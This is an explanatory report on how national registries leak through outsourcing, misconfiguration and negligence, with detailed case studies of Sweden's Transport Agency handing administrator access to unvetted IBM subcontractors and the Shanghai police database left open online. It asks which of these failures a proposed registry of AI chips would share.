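# How national registries leak through outsourcing, misconfiguration and negligence, and which of these failures a compute registry would share

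## What a national registry is and how its records can be exposed

A national registry is a database that a state keeps, or has someone else keep, to list every person, object or facility of one kind. Population registers list residents, vehicle registers list cars and their owners, and facility registers list sites such as nuclear plants. Governments use them to levy taxes, run elections, trace stolen cars and inspect dangerous places. A registry's completeness makes it useful, but also makes a copy valuable to a thief, a stalker or a foreign army.

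Many of the largest exposures of such databases happened without spying, although foreign intelligence services do steal them too. Sweden's Transport Agency gave a contractor's staff access without security clearance (the state vetting required to handle secret information), police in Shanghai left a database open on the internet, and Indian government offices published citizens' Aadhaar identity numbers. What goes wrong in these cases, and would the same things go wrong with a registry of AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run advanced AI systems? Researchers have repeatedly proposed such a registry so that a government would know who has the means to build those systems.

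### The path of one record

Suppose Ilse Marten buys a van. Her country's vehicle register gains a record with her name and address, the number plate, the chassis number and the date of sale. That record goes through six steps: collection, storage, administration, lookup by authorized users, sharing or publication, and deletion.

The steps condense longer lists in law and policy. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines "processing" to include operations from collection and storage to consultation, disclosure and erasure. *Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, has a similar list that runs from "create" to "dispose of". Neither list has administration as a separate operation, though OMB's "maintain"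 comes close. Administration needs its own step because administrators can often read more of the records than anyone else.

At collection, the van dealer fills in a form and sends it to the agency through a web portal. The dealer, the clerk who checks the form and whoever runs the portal can all read Ilse's record. The dealer and the clerk see one form at a time, so their carelessness exposes few people. The portal is riskier if old forms accumulate in it.

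The record is stored with several million others on a server, either in the agency's own building or in a company's data center. Nobody needs to read it there. If the settings are right, it can be reached only through the register's own software and the administrators' accounts. If they are wrong, anyone with an internet connection may be able to read everything. Each backup is another complete copy with its own settings, which must also be right.

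Administration means installing updates, moving data to new machines and repairing faults. The people who do this work are *privileged users*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as people authorized, and therefore trusted, to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Such a technician may be able to read Ilse's record along with everybody else's, and may work for a contractor or subcontractor. GDPR calls a firm in this position a "processor", which handles data on behalf of the "controller" that decides what the data are for. Under the US statute that OMB quotes, the head of an agency remains responsible for protecting systems that a contractor operates for the agency.

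Lookup is the step the registry exists for. A police officer types in Ilse's plate after an accident, and an insurer checks that she owns the van. Thousands of people may have accounts that let them read her record, but only by searching for it. How much any one of them can collect depends on how many queries the system permits and whether anyone checks the reasons for them. OMB counts it as a breach when an authorized user reads personal data for an unauthorized purpose, such as finding out where a former partner lives.

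The register's managers then share or publish its records. The tax office receives a copy of the register every night, a toll company receives one every month, and a public website shows prospective buyers the history of any van. The managers can no longer name everyone who can read Ilse's record, because the tax office and the toll company have their own administrators and contractors. Even a list of recipients may be incomplete, because GDPR's definition of "recipient" leaves out public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry.

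Finally, Ilse scraps the van and the register deletes the record. Last month's backup still contains it. The tax office and the toll company also keep their copies, unless someone tells them to delete the record and they comply.

### What "leak" can mean

Several quite different things can happen to Ilse's record along this path, and five terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
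|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A state in which people without authority could read the data, whether or not there is evidence that anyone did | For one weekend the portal shows Ilse's form to any visitor, and nobody knows whether a visitor came |
| Confirmed copying | Evidence that someone without authority took the data | A stranger posts 10,000 records on a forum, Ilse's among them, and they match the register |
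| Misconfiguration | A setting, such as a missing password or an over-wide permission, that opens a system its software could have kept closed | A technician loads the register onto a test server and forgets to switch on the password check |
| Privileged access | The access of administrators and support staff, who can read or copy a whole system | An engineer who comes in at night to repair a slow database could copy all of it to a laptop |
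| Downstream copy | Registry data that another agency or firm holds, outside the registry's own controls | The toll company keeps last year's file on a shared drive that the register's managers have never seen |

The terms overlap. A misconfiguration can cause an exposure, while privileged access is a normal part of running any database and becomes an exposure only when the wrong people have it. Misconfiguration is also narrower than "security hole". One definition in NIST's *misconfiguration* entry distinguishes it from flaws in the software itself, although NIST generally groups both under "vulnerability". The distinction affects who is to blame, because a software flaw starts with the vendor and the data holder has to wait for a repair before installing it, whereas the holder or its contractor is responsible for a wrong setting and could have corrected it at any time.

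News reports confuse exposure with confirmed copying more often than any other pair of these terms. Telling the two apart often depends on the quality of the holder's logs. OMB tells agencies to require in their contracts that contractors be able to determine what information "was or could have been accessed and by whom" and construct a timeline of user activity. Without such records, a statement that there is no evidence of copying means little, because the data may be untouched or many people may have downloaded it.

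So a journalist who writes that a registry "leaked" may mean that a stranger could have read it, that a stranger did read it, that a contractor's staff had too much access, or that another office misplaced its copy. Official definitions also differ. OMB's definition of a breach includes cases where an unauthorized person "potentially accesses" personal data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual statistical survey of security incidents, counts only confirmed disclosure and explicitly excludes potential exposure. Ilse's weekend on the open portal is therefore a breach under OMB's definition but not under Verizon's. The law firm Hunton pointed out that OMB's definition is also broader than many US state breach notification laws because it includes potential access.

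OMB's examples of a breach range from a lost laptop, an email sent to the wrong address or a conversation overheard by an outsider to an employee selling records, a file accidentally posted on a public website or an intruder in a computer system. These could cause anything from no harm to a great deal, and none of the definitions measures that harm. The figure in a headline doesn't measure it either, and is often the number of people in the database rather than the number whose records were taken.

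The OMB and GDPR definitions of a breach cover only information about people, so they would probably exclude a record that a company keeps 20,000 chips in a certain building. NIST's *Privacy Breach* entry adapts the OMB wording to "data" in general, so it would fit a registry of chips as well as one of vans.

### Where negligence ends and espionage begins

Verizon sorts events by who acted and by what they did, and it keeps Error and Misuse apart from Hacking. For registries, it is simpler and usually enough to ask what opened the data. A case counts as negligent exposure if the holder's own decision or carelessness opened the registry, even if a criminal then took the contents. The Shanghai police database meets this definition. Hmaidi and Arcesati report in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* that anyone could read it without credentials for more than a year before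 hackers offered the contents for sale. The 2015 theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management does not meet it, because a foreign adversary broke in and took them, although the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) judged the theft preventable.

A breach cannot be classed as negligence just because it was preventable. Most successful intrusions look preventable in hindsight, so this test would class most espionage as negligence.

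The attack on the UK Electoral Commission, which holds copies of the electoral register, is harder to classify because it involved both negligence and, probably, espionage. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), which oversees data protection in Britain, found that hackers entered the commission's email server in August 2021 by impersonating a user account and exploiting known software flaws. The vendor had released patches in April and May of that year, but the commission had not installed them. Many accounts also still had passwords identical or similar to those the service desk had first issued. The hackers kept their access until October 2022, on servers that contained the personal information of about 40 million people. The ICO thought it highly likely that basic precautions would have prevented the breach. It found no evidence of direct harm and had no reason to believe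 that anyone had misused the data. Computer Weekly's *Basic failures led to hack of Electoral Commission data* reports that the British government identified hackers linked to the Chinese state as the likely culprits.

One way to tell a leak from an intrusion is to ask whether a stranger could have read the data without breaking in, or an insider could have read it using only the access the holder had granted. In Shanghai, a stranger could. At the Electoral Commission, the hackers had to pose as a user and exploit a flaw, which makes it an intrusion by this test, though neglect made it much easier. Someone who thinks a password issued by the service desk offers no protection could reasonably disagree.

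Negligence is also hard to separate from espionage because nobody may know who accessed an unprotected database. A foreign service that quietly copied one would have no reason to disclose it. An exposure is negligent if it did not take a spy to cause it, even though a spy may have taken advantage of it. Cases involving insiders can combine the two. An intelligence officer who bribes a clerk to look up addresses is committing espionage, but if the clerk could download the entire register because nobody had limited the account, the agency is responsible for the scale of the loss.

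### Why other registries are the evidence

A compute registry is a government record of advanced AI chips and the data centers that house them. It lists who owns them, where they are and, in some proposals, who uses them. *OHGOOD*, an essay that sketches an organization to keep such a registry, describes the registry as core to many proposals for governing AI through its hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out a version in which data center operators would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and the entry would be updated with the new owner after a sale. The research group Convergence Analysis proposed assigning the US registry to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips.

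Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence. US policy has since moved closer to tracking, mostly through measures other than a central system. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a BIS rule of November 2026 that requires licenses for certain sales abroad and obliges exporters and data centers to investigate their customers. The Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where chips are, was still only under consideration for the annual defense bill that month, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

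A compute registry therefore has no history of failures to study, so the evidence has to come from registries of other things. Vehicle registers have the most similar records, because a chip, like a vehicle, would have an identifying number and a series of owners, and would eventually be scrapped. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a physical identifier on each chip and mandatory reports of transfers from producers, sellers and resellers, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry that would also record decommissioning. Facility registers are the closest match in sensitivity, because revealing the locations of sites can be dangerous in itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly compares a chip registry to the accounting systems that track nuclear material. Population registers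 cover the least similar subject, but they have many users and many downstream copies, so they provide the most evidence about lookup and sharing.

Existing national registries are a better guide to how a compute registry could fail than to how often it would. A missing password exposes a table of chips just as it exposes a table of vans, and a contractor's administrator can copy either one. But a compute registry might list a few hundred companies, while a population register lists millions of residents, and perhaps a few dozen officials would have reason to consult it. With fewer accounts, there would be fewer chances for someone to misuse their access to look up records, but a single misplaced file could still contain the whole registry.

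## Outsourced operation: Sweden's Transport Agency

When an agency outsources its IT operation, the contractor's technicians run its servers and administer the registry, which gives them privileged access. Sweden's Transport Agency outsourced the operation of the national road traffic register, which covers every vehicle and driver in the country, in 2015, and gave technicians abroad access before anyone had vetted them. The government later appointed the judge Thomas Bull to find out why. *Granskning av Transportstyrelsens upphandling av it-drift* (Bull, Kristiansson and colleagues, 2018), the resulting report, draws on about thirty interviews and the agency's minutes.

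### What the contractor receives

The contract made IBM Sweden responsible for keeping the agency's hardware, network and programs working. This work is hard to do without access to the data. The contractor gets the administrators' accounts and the backups. The most powerful accounts are those that manage other accounts, because their holders can give anyone else access. Whoever runs the firewalls decides which outside computers can reach the registry. Encryption can keep some data from the technicians, but only if the agency holds the keys itself. Even then, the software that searches a register normally has to work on readable data.

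The contractor may also pass the work on. In August 2015 IBM planned to manage the service from Sweden and do much of the work through subcontractors in the Czech Republic, Romania, Hungary and Ireland. The servers were to stay where they were. In its *Statement about the information in media regarding our IT public procurement*, issued when the affair became public, the Swedish Transport Agency emphasized that all equipment, programs and data had been in Sweden the whole time. But a technician in Serbia can read a Swedish server over the network, and Bull and colleagues concluded that the agency had transferred personal data outside the EU simply by giving staff in Serbia access.

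IBM's staff received the same unusually broad access that the previous operator's staff had held. The agency's systems had grown together since the 1970s, and its managers had set permissions to make administration easy. In practice, every technician could administer every system and all the data.

### Why a promise of secrecy does not replace a clearance

A confidentiality agreement gives the state or the employer grounds for action if a person who signed it reveals what they see at work. A security clearance is meant to establish beforehand whether the person should have access at all. In Sweden it involves an interview, an assessment of loyalty and reliability, and a check against police registers. The Security Service, Sweden's domestic intelligence agency, told Bull and colleagues that the register check is about 10 percent of the work and that the other 90 percent is the agency's own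 assessment, including interviews and training.

A confidentiality agreement does not screen out people who already work for a foreign intelligence service, because they will sign it too. A Swedish agency may also have little means of enforcing the agreement against someone who lives abroad, and punishing someone after a leak does not make a revealed identity secret again.

Clearance is also limited because the Security Service cannot carry out a meaningful register check on a foreign citizen who works abroad. The Transport Agency discovered this late, and Bull and colleagues could not determine exactly when. The agency's IT director remembered learning it in September 2015, but the project owner said that in late October people were still discussing how many weeks the approvals would take. The manager responsible for relations with IBM said that he and IBM learned it only at the end of the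 following summer. Much of the agency therefore spent months waiting for approvals that were impossible to obtain.

The *security protection agreement* added to the confusion. In it, a supplier agrees to organize its own security, train its staff and have them vetted. IBM Sweden signed one in April 2015, and the project team spent the summer trying to get the subcontractors to sign. Signing only allows the vetting to begin, and nobody should get access until the vetting is finished. Some IBM employees hesitated about background checks, and some refused to sign anything with the Transport Agency because their obligations were to IBM.

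### The deadline and the missing inventory

Until 2015, Trafikverket, the state agency responsible for Sweden's roads and railways, ran the Transport Agency's systems. The Transport Agency was under pressure to save money and thought Trafikverket charged more than the market price. Trafikverket had also decided to stop providing IT to outside customers and was letting its specialists go.

The agency signed with IBM on April 14, 2015, and expected the company to take over on September 1, with the Swedish summer holidays in between. The agency was also running two other large IT procurements at the time. In May its managers told the board that every month of delay would cost about 10 million kronor.

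The agency also handed over systems without knowing how much protection most of their contents needed. A preliminary study from 2013 had found that it had classified the information in only about 10 of its 144 IT systems. One man did almost all the work on protecting secret information. Only a handful of roughly a hundred applications had an operating manual, and staff put some of the documentation through Google Translate so that IBM's technicians could read it.

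Secrecy had made this ignorance worse. The register contains *qualified protected identities*, false personal details that the state enters in its own records to protect people whose real identities matter to national security. Staffan Widlert, a former director-general, recalled a meeting where the Security Service and the Armed Forces outlined the secret parts of the registers. He came away believing that the less the agency's staff knew and said about them, the better. Others remembered advice to hide the secret entries among the ordinary ones. That may work against a clerk who looks up one car at a time, but it protects poorly against an administrator who can copy the whole register.

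So most managers believed that only the production of driving licences was sensitive, and the tender required vetted staff for that and for one secure government network. An IT security specialist told the inquiry that the abbreviation for licence production was a code word for all the especially sensitive systems, and that everyone in the procurement knew it, but the procurement's project owner had taken it literally. IBM read the same documents and expected the agency to identify a limited part of the system that held secrets. Over the summer and autumn it became clear that the agency could not, because all parts of the system were connected.

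### Four decisions to depart from the law

Maria Ågren had only recently become director-general when the handover began. On May 20, 2015, she signed a document that, according to its title, departed from "applicable legislation" and the agency's own rules on access. It listed the Protective Security Act, the Personal Data Act and the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act.

The document gave the agency two options. It could finish the vetting first, which would take an estimated one to two months plus training time. Or it could continue the work and accept the risk of revealing sensitive information, attracting bad publicity and breaking the law. Under the second option, staff would compensate for the missing vetting by signing personal confidentiality undertakings and would receive instructions on handling the material. Bull and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had arranged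 even these measures before the work continued.

Three more decisions followed.

| Signed in 2015 | What the decision changed |
|---|---|
| May 20 | IBM could start learning the systems before the vetting and the subcontractors' agreements were complete |
| July 8, after approval by telephone during Ågren's holiday | Staff of IBM and its subcontractors could receive accounts in the systems |
| September 8, after another approval by telephone | The subcontractors got until September 21, instead of August 11, to submit their security agreements |
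| September 21 | The departure would end on October 31, the day before IBM took over |

Several of the agency's security staff said they had intended the first document to show the director-general, Ågren, that the security work could not be skipped, and were astonished when she signed it. Others who had been involved contradicted them. Ågren later said she had believed the decisions were permitted, temporary exemptions. Bull and colleagues doubted both accounts.

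The serious access began in August, when the project started ordering administrator accounts. On August 14 a security specialist recorded 15 orders, and two repeats, for people who had not had a register check and whose employer had no security agreement with the agency. The specialist also noted that the project had removed the IT security function from the approval chain. According to the manager who authorized the accounts, about 30 people at IBM and its subcontractors received administrator rights without vetting.

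At least two people at a Czech subcontractor got their accounts that month. Staff at a firm in Serbia got theirs in September. The agency did not formally approve that firm as a subcontractor until February 2016, and apparently still had no signed security agreement with it in May 2016. Trafikverket's staff had objected to having unvetted people on their premises, so IBM's technicians sat in a conference room and watched the work on a screen.

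In October the agency and IBM amended the security agreement to let technicians start work once their vetting had begun, or without any vetting in an emergency. Bull and colleagues found that the amendment contravened the Protective Security Act, though by then it changed little in practice. IBM took over on November 1.

According to The Local's *Swedish authority handed over 'keys to the Kingdom' in IT security slip-up*, Ågren saw no other option because Trafikverket was already losing its staff. The Transport Agency asked Trafikverket for two extra months and got them, but never asked for more. Widlert thought that Trafikverket would have had to continue if its director-general had been asked directly, and that the ministry could have settled any refusal. Trafikverket's IT director thought an extension was technically possible if the Transport Agency paid for it. One of Trafikverket's project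 managers said that it would have needed to know by February 2014. Because the witnesses disagree, we can conclude only that the Transport Agency treated a longer extension as impossible without finding out whether it was.

The written decisions drew most of the later outrage, but Bull and colleagues thought the real failures were elsewhere. The decisions recorded things that were already happening or planned, and in their view the agency would probably otherwise have done the same things without writing them down. The decisions led the Security Service to investigate, so an agency that kept worse records might have escaped notice, which makes it hard to know how common such cases are.

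### The Security Service steps in, slowly

The agency's head of protective security reported the first decision to the Security Service on June 15, 2015. Two days later he recorded that he had also warned Ågren that, as a result, the Armed Forces, the Security Service and the police might no longer be able to use their protected identities. Ågren signed to confirm receiving the information and, as far as the inquiry could tell, did nothing in particular about it.

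The Security Service did not open a formal inspection until September 25. Its written recommendations, which included stopping all or part of the outsourcing, arrived on November 25, more than three weeks after IBM had taken over. By then the agency's managers believed that stopping would shut down all their IT systems for a long time. The law at the time allowed the Service only to make recommendations, and the Service did not ask the agency to report back. Many people at the Transport Agency took the slow pace of the inspection to mean that the matter was not urgent.

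Ågren said she understood how serious the situation was only at a meeting with the Security Service on February 1, 2016, six days after the Service had opened a criminal investigation. The agency then had IBM block unvetted foreign staff from two systems, first by removing their direct access and later by closing an indirect route. About 70 unvetted people abroad had originally held accounts, and Swedish staff gradually replaced them.

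The Swedish Transport Agency said publicly that approved personnel in Sweden had handled "all main administration of servers" since May 2016. But the inquiry was told that people in Denmark, the Czech Republic and Romania were still helping to run the servers in January 2017, and that people in Serbia monitored the systems until the end of that month. The word "main" may reconcile the two accounts, but few readers of the statement would have guessed that people abroad were still involved. The agency told the inquiry that no foreign personnel remained after October 1, 2017.

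### Ågren's fine and the political crisis

The government removed Ågren in January 2017 without giving a public reason. The explanation emerged that July, when the press reported that Ågren had accepted a fine of 70,000 kronor, then about $8,500, for carelessness with secret information.

Prime Minister Stefan Löfven called the affair a disaster. According to European Sources Online's *Political tension in Sweden following reports of IT leak* (2017), he also disclosed that ministers had known since 2016 without telling him. The opposition, which had a majority in parliament, announced a no-confidence motion against three of them. Infrastructure minister Anna Johansson and interior minister Anders Ygeman left the government on July 27, while defence minister Peter Hultqvist stayed.

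The ministries had received earlier hints. In September 2015, the Security Service told the Government Offices about its planned inspection. That December, the Transport Agency submitted a report describing hurried schedules, missing risk analyses and subcontractors outside the EU. The inquiry found no sign that anyone in government had asked the agency for more information when the report arrived.

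Bull and colleagues held the agency's leadership mainly responsible, including the board and Widlert as well as Ågren. They also blamed department heads who had failed to classify their information, project leaders who had not taken the security staff's warnings seriously, and the security staff themselves, who had worded the warnings unclearly.

### What the technicians could read, and whether anyone copied it

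Newspapers and websites published increasingly alarming lists of what had leaked. The Local, citing the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, reported that the information covered all vehicles in the country, including police and military vehicles, and that administrators in the Czech Republic had full access to all data and logs. ITPro's *Sweden leaked confidential data to IBM in outsourcing deal* reported further claims about witness protection and criminal records and included some official replies. Lists that circulated online added fighter pilots and members of secret military units.

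Some of these claims are better supported than others. The agency acknowledged that the data included people with protected identities, and the inquiry confirms that it handled qualified protected identities. The register also holds medical information relevant to driving licences and information about offences, which may explain the reports of criminal records. The government denied that the data included details of military vehicles. The agency's public statement does not list the data involved, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim about pilots and secret units.

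The claim of "full access" also needs qualifying. In a report to the government in January 2018, the agency wrote that IBM's personnel could in practice reach its whole IT environment and the information there, but that only vetted Swedish staff had received accounts on the mainframe and in licence production. These statements are somewhat hard to reconcile, and the indirect route that IBM had to close in 2016 suggests that a list of accounts may not show everything a technician can reach.

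Retellings of the affair often mix in a separate incident, in which the agency mistakenly emailed companies that subscribe to the register a file that included data on protected people. That mistake did not depend on an outside administrator, so vetting every technician at IBM would not have prevented it.

The register's exposure is therefore well established, but no public evidence confirms that anyone copied it. The agency said it had no indications that anyone had spread the data improperly, but this is weaker evidence because the agency was not monitoring how people used the systems when IBM took over. Its staff had identified the lack of a log analysis tool as a risk in 2010 and again in 2012, and they were still introducing one in 2016. If the Czech administrators could also access the logs, as The Local reported, the existing logs would be weaker evidence too.

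Official findings on harm are mostly secret. The public version of the Security Service's report blacks out the section on whether the affair damaged national security. Regeringen's *Uppdrag att kartlägga hanteringen av vissa uppgifter* (2017), a government order issued that August, required the agency to map what unvetted people had handled and assess the damage done or risked. Parliament's constitutional committee, Konstitutionsutskottet, omitted passages that might be secret when it published its hearing with the head of the Security Service. The security expert Johan Wiktorin warned of close ties between Serbian and Russian intelligence and said that, in the worst case, foreign services had gained a way into the systems. His warning is a reason to vet people, but not evidence that anyone exploited the opportunity.

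An exposure can do harm even if nobody copies the data, because an intelligence service that cannot rule out copying may have to stop using a protected identity.

### Two neighbouring cases

Norway had a similar scandal the same year, also over what administrators could access. Helse Sør-Øst, the authority responsible for public hospitals in the country's south-east, had hired an international IT company to modernize and run its infrastructure. In spring 2017 the broadcaster NRK reported that technicians abroad had gained access to systems containing patient data, and the authority suspended the project.

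In the Swiss case, ransomware attackers in 2023 stole and published data from Xplain, a company that supplied software to Swiss police and other security authorities. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2024 that the stolen data came to about 1.3 million files, of which about 65,000 were relevant to the federal administration. About 5,000 of those contained sensitive information such as personal data.

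The attackers got these files from the supplier's systems, where government material had accumulated. This was an intrusion by the test of whether a stranger had to break in. But an agency can reduce the damage from such an attack by sending its supplier less data and making sure the supplier deletes it. Vetting the supplier's staff would have done little to limit how much data the supplier received or kept.

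### Is outsourcing the mistake?

Bull and colleagues considered it natural for many agencies to buy IT operation from a specialist, because it is a fairly standard service that demands a lot of technical skill, and a specialist may do it better and more cheaply. A large operator can have people on duty at night and install security updates promptly. The UK Electoral Commission left its email server unpatched for months, and a competent contractor might well have prevented that.

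The Transport Agency's data was not well protected even before IBM arrived. Trafikverket's technicians already had access to practically everything. In April 2015, before the handover began, Sweden's National Audit Office reported that the Transport Agency gave employees higher permissions than they needed and had no control to ensure that former employees lost theirs. Keeping the work inside the state would have left these faults in place, but it would have avoided giving access to unvetted people in several other countries.

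The strongest argument against outsourcing in this case is that it was hard to undo. In late 2016, the agency estimated that neither a new tender nor taking the work back would solve its problems for two to three years. It renegotiated with IBM instead. The revised contract, signed in June 2017, required vetted staff in Sweden and kept all sensitive data inside the country. The agency's finance director put the extra cost at about 190 million kronor over five years, which would still leave the total below what the agency had paid before IBM. Bull and colleagues could not verify the calculation. If it is right, the added security used up much, but not all, of the expected saving.

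Better contracts are the usual remedy, but they would not have been enough here. Svärd (2019), in *The impact of new public management through outsourcing on the management of government information*, a case study based on archivists' views, sensibly recommends clauses on managing information and having archivists, lawyers and IT staff help draft them. Bull and colleagues judged that the existing security agreement could have protected the data well if the agency had made the required preparations. As far as they could see, the agency had made none of them when it signed.

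The revised contract treats all of the agency's data as sensitive, because the agency still could not tell which parts were. Bull and colleagues objected that vetting everybody is expensive, and that protecting everything equally may weaken the protection of the data that matters most. This is a good objection for a register of every driver in Sweden, but it has less force for a compute registry, which would be far smaller. Almost all of a compute registry's data might be sensitive, and a handful of vetted administrators could manage all of it.

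### What Swedish law now requires

Sweden changed its rules soon after the scandal. From April 2018, state agencies had to consult the Security Service or the Armed Forces before outsourcing certain security-sensitive work, and the authority they consulted could stop the outsourcing. A new Protective Security Act replaced the old one in April 2019, and amendments tightened it further from December 2021.

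An organization that wants to give a supplier access to security-sensitive activities must now first identify what the supplier could reach and assess whether the arrangement is suitable. In the more sensitive cases it must then consult its supervisory authority, which can demand changes or prohibit the deal. The authority can also fine a state agency up to 10 million kronor for violations. If such a law had applied in June 2015, the Security Service could have answered that month's letter with an order.

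The law still works only if an agency recognizes that it has something to protect. The Transport Agency produced its first security analysis in 2014, five years after its founding and only because the Security Service had asked for one. The Service found that the analysis discussed vulnerabilities without identifying what needed protection. Only a few people at the agency learned of it, and it played no part in the procurement. Managers who believe that their only secrets are in the driving licence factory may see no reason to consult anyone about the rest.

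## Databases left open on the internet: the Shanghai police records

For more than a year, Shanghai's police kept a huge collection of personal records behind a web page with no password. IBM's technicians could read Sweden's traffic register because somebody had ordered accounts for them, but anyone who found the Shanghai page could read the records without an account. At least two foreign researchers and an unknown number of other people found it before the press did.

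### How a closed database comes open

A *search database* stores records so that a computer can quickly find the matching ones among hundreds of millions. Shanghai's police used Elasticsearch, a common product that sorts its contents into *indexes*, roughly one for each kind of record. Most people use such a database through a *dashboard*, a website that turns their clicks into queries and displays the results. Administrators also use the dashboard to manage the data. Its address can be private, reachable only from the owner's network, or public, reachable from any computer on the internet. A *login* requires visitors to give a name and password.

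A database that is closed to outsiders can still leak through its dashboard. A stranger who contacts the database directly gets an error message, but the dashboard has to reach every record, and the database answers the queries that come through it. If the dashboard has a public address and no login, the stranger can use it just as a police officer would. LeakIX's *What we know about the China Leak* (2022), a technical account from a service that indexes exposed systems, describes this kind of relay in the Shanghai case. The Wall Street Journal, in an extract in Slashdot's *China Police Database Was Left Open Online for Over a Year*, could therefore report both that the police had stored the records securely and that anyone with fairly basic technical knowledge could copy them.

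The police in Jiangsu, the province next to Shanghai, had made a similar mistake by 2019. A researcher found more than 90 million of their records on the internet. According to Tripwire, the department required a login for its administrators' console but had a dashboard that anyone could open.

Security companies, researchers and criminals routinely find these addresses by running programs that contact one internet address after another and record what kind of software responds. Some publish the results, so anyone can look up exposed databases without scanning. The Nation Thailand, reporting on an open database with more than 106 million records of visitors to Thailand, described experiments in which attackers found decoy databases within hours. Scanning finds a server regardless of what it contains, so a small or obscure registry is no safer than a famous one.

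### From the open dashboard to the sale

The database was on Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Radio Free Asia's *Shanghai data breach exposes suppression of 'white-hat' security research in China* reports that in July 2019 Alibaba Cloud won a police contract for a platform that was to include a search function, with a budget of 22.53 million yuan, then about $3.3 million. It is unclear whether the exposed database came from that project. Radio Free Asia also reports that a programmer had backed up the data to Alibaba's cloud and made it readable through a dashboard by mistake.

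The dashboard was open by April 2021 at the latest. LeakIX's findings suggest that nobody had to switch off any protection to expose it. According to Alibaba's documentation, the dashboard got a public address by default when a customer set up the database on a public network. The database software dated from 2017 and had no built-in login, so the owner needed a paid license or another company's add-on to add one. None of the 33 servers had the software maker's security package. The exposure was still a misconfiguration, because the police or their contractor could have added a login or kept the dashboard off the public internet.

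Vinny Troia, who runs a company that searches the web for open databases, found the Shanghai police database around January 2022. Troia told CNN that he downloaded one of its main indexes, which appeared to cover nearly 970 million Chinese citizens (Xiong, Ritchie and Gan, *Nearly one billion people in China had their personal data leaked*). By the definitions used here, that is confirmed copying, and it happened months before anyone offered the data for sale. Bob Diachenko, a security researcher in Ukraine, found the database in April.

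According to Diachenko, someone copied the data in mid-June, deleted it and left a note demanding 10 bitcoin for its return. LeakIX's probes first detected ransom messages around June 26. LeakIX inferred from the messages' labels that at least four groups had got into the database. But the Journal quoted those labels as the text of a single note, so the number of groups is uncertain.

On June 30, a user called ChinaDan advertised the data on a hacker forum. Global Voices' *China* (2022) gives the size as 23.88 terabytes and the price as 10 bitcoin, about $200,000. The price matched the ransom demand, but it is not clear that the same person was behind both. By July 1 the ransom note was gone, and the database contained only about 7 gigabytes. Diachenko took this to mean that the owners had kept storing new data in the same open database after somebody emptied it. Reports differ on whether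 access ended that day or over the following weekend.

### What reporters could check

ChinaDan had posted a sample of 750,000 entries, and reporters telephoned people whose numbers were in it. Five of them confirmed everything to the Wall Street Journal, including details of police cases that would be hard to get from anyone but the police, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *Vast Leaked Cache of Chinese Police Files Offered for Sale*. Fortune (2022) later reported that the newspaper's count had risen to nine. The news agency AFP contacted more than a dozen people, and at least four confirmed their details, as Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported. At least ten people confirmed theirs to Radio Free Asia. CNN verified more than two dozen entries but could not access the original database.

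These calls show that the sample contained real people and real police records, but not how many people the whole database covered, and ChinaDan chose the sample. Yi Fuxian, who studies Chinese population statistics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, found that the sample included people from almost every county in China and was consistent with the 2010 census. That makes it less likely that ChinaDan had padded a small local file.

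The Chinese authorities never confirmed that one billion people were in the database or that it belonged to the Shanghai police. The police did not answer reporters' questions, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Shanghai data leak* reports that censors blocked social media searches for that phrase. The evidence for a police source is still strong. The sample contained case reports, and Alibaba employees confirmed that the database was on the company's cloud, according to IT Pro's *Chinese authorities summon Alibaba executives over data breach*.

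The figure of one billion people is less well supported. Robert Potter, co-founder of the security firm Internet 2.0, doubted it from the start. In February 2025 the security company SpyCloud obtained a copy of what appears to be the index of citizens, which was then circulating among criminals. SpyCloud's *What Insights Can We Gain from 1 Billion Leaked Chinese National ID* reports that the copy had about 961 million rows but only 104.8 million distinct, valid ID numbers, so each number appeared about nine times on average. If the copy is complete, the seller counted rows rather than people, and the index covered about a tenth as many people as the headlines claimed.

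A hundred million people is still several times the population of Shanghai. SpyCloud found ID numbers from every province, and the count from Gansu, a poor province far to the west, equaled about 16 percent of its population. But the database was one city police force's collection, not a copy of China's population register. It held police reports alongside a delivery company's files, which included instructions on where to leave parcels.

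Soon after the leak, one woman told Radio Free Asia that she had been getting two or three calls a day from unknown numbers, though this doesn't prove that the leak caused them. SpyCloud found stronger evidence of misuse in a criminal lookup service that was answering queries about named people with data that appeared to come from the Shanghai database.

Experts disagreed about how much the contents mattered. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos thought most of the data resembled what advertising companies already have. Troy Hunt, an Australian security specialist, worried more about the police reports, which could describe domestic violence and child abuse and could be used for extortion. Wisniewski was probably right about most of the rows, but CNN's reporters found entries of a kind advertisers don't have. In one, a mother accused a relative of raping her small daughter. Another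 was about a man police had summoned for using Twitter.

### The dispute over blame

In mid-July the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Shanghai authorities had called in Alibaba executives for talks. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) named one of them as Chen Xuesong, who headed the cloud unit's work for police forces. Alibaba's engineers had cut off access to the database and begun reviewing the code. Alibaba's shares opened 5.7 percent lower in Hong Kong.

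Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, thought the authorities were shifting the blame. In *Chinese public databases leaks reveal growing dissatisfaction with authorities*, she argued that the owner of the data is ultimately responsible for securing it in any cloud contract, and that Alibaba's cloud had offered the means to do so. Experts who spoke to CNN also faulted the owner.

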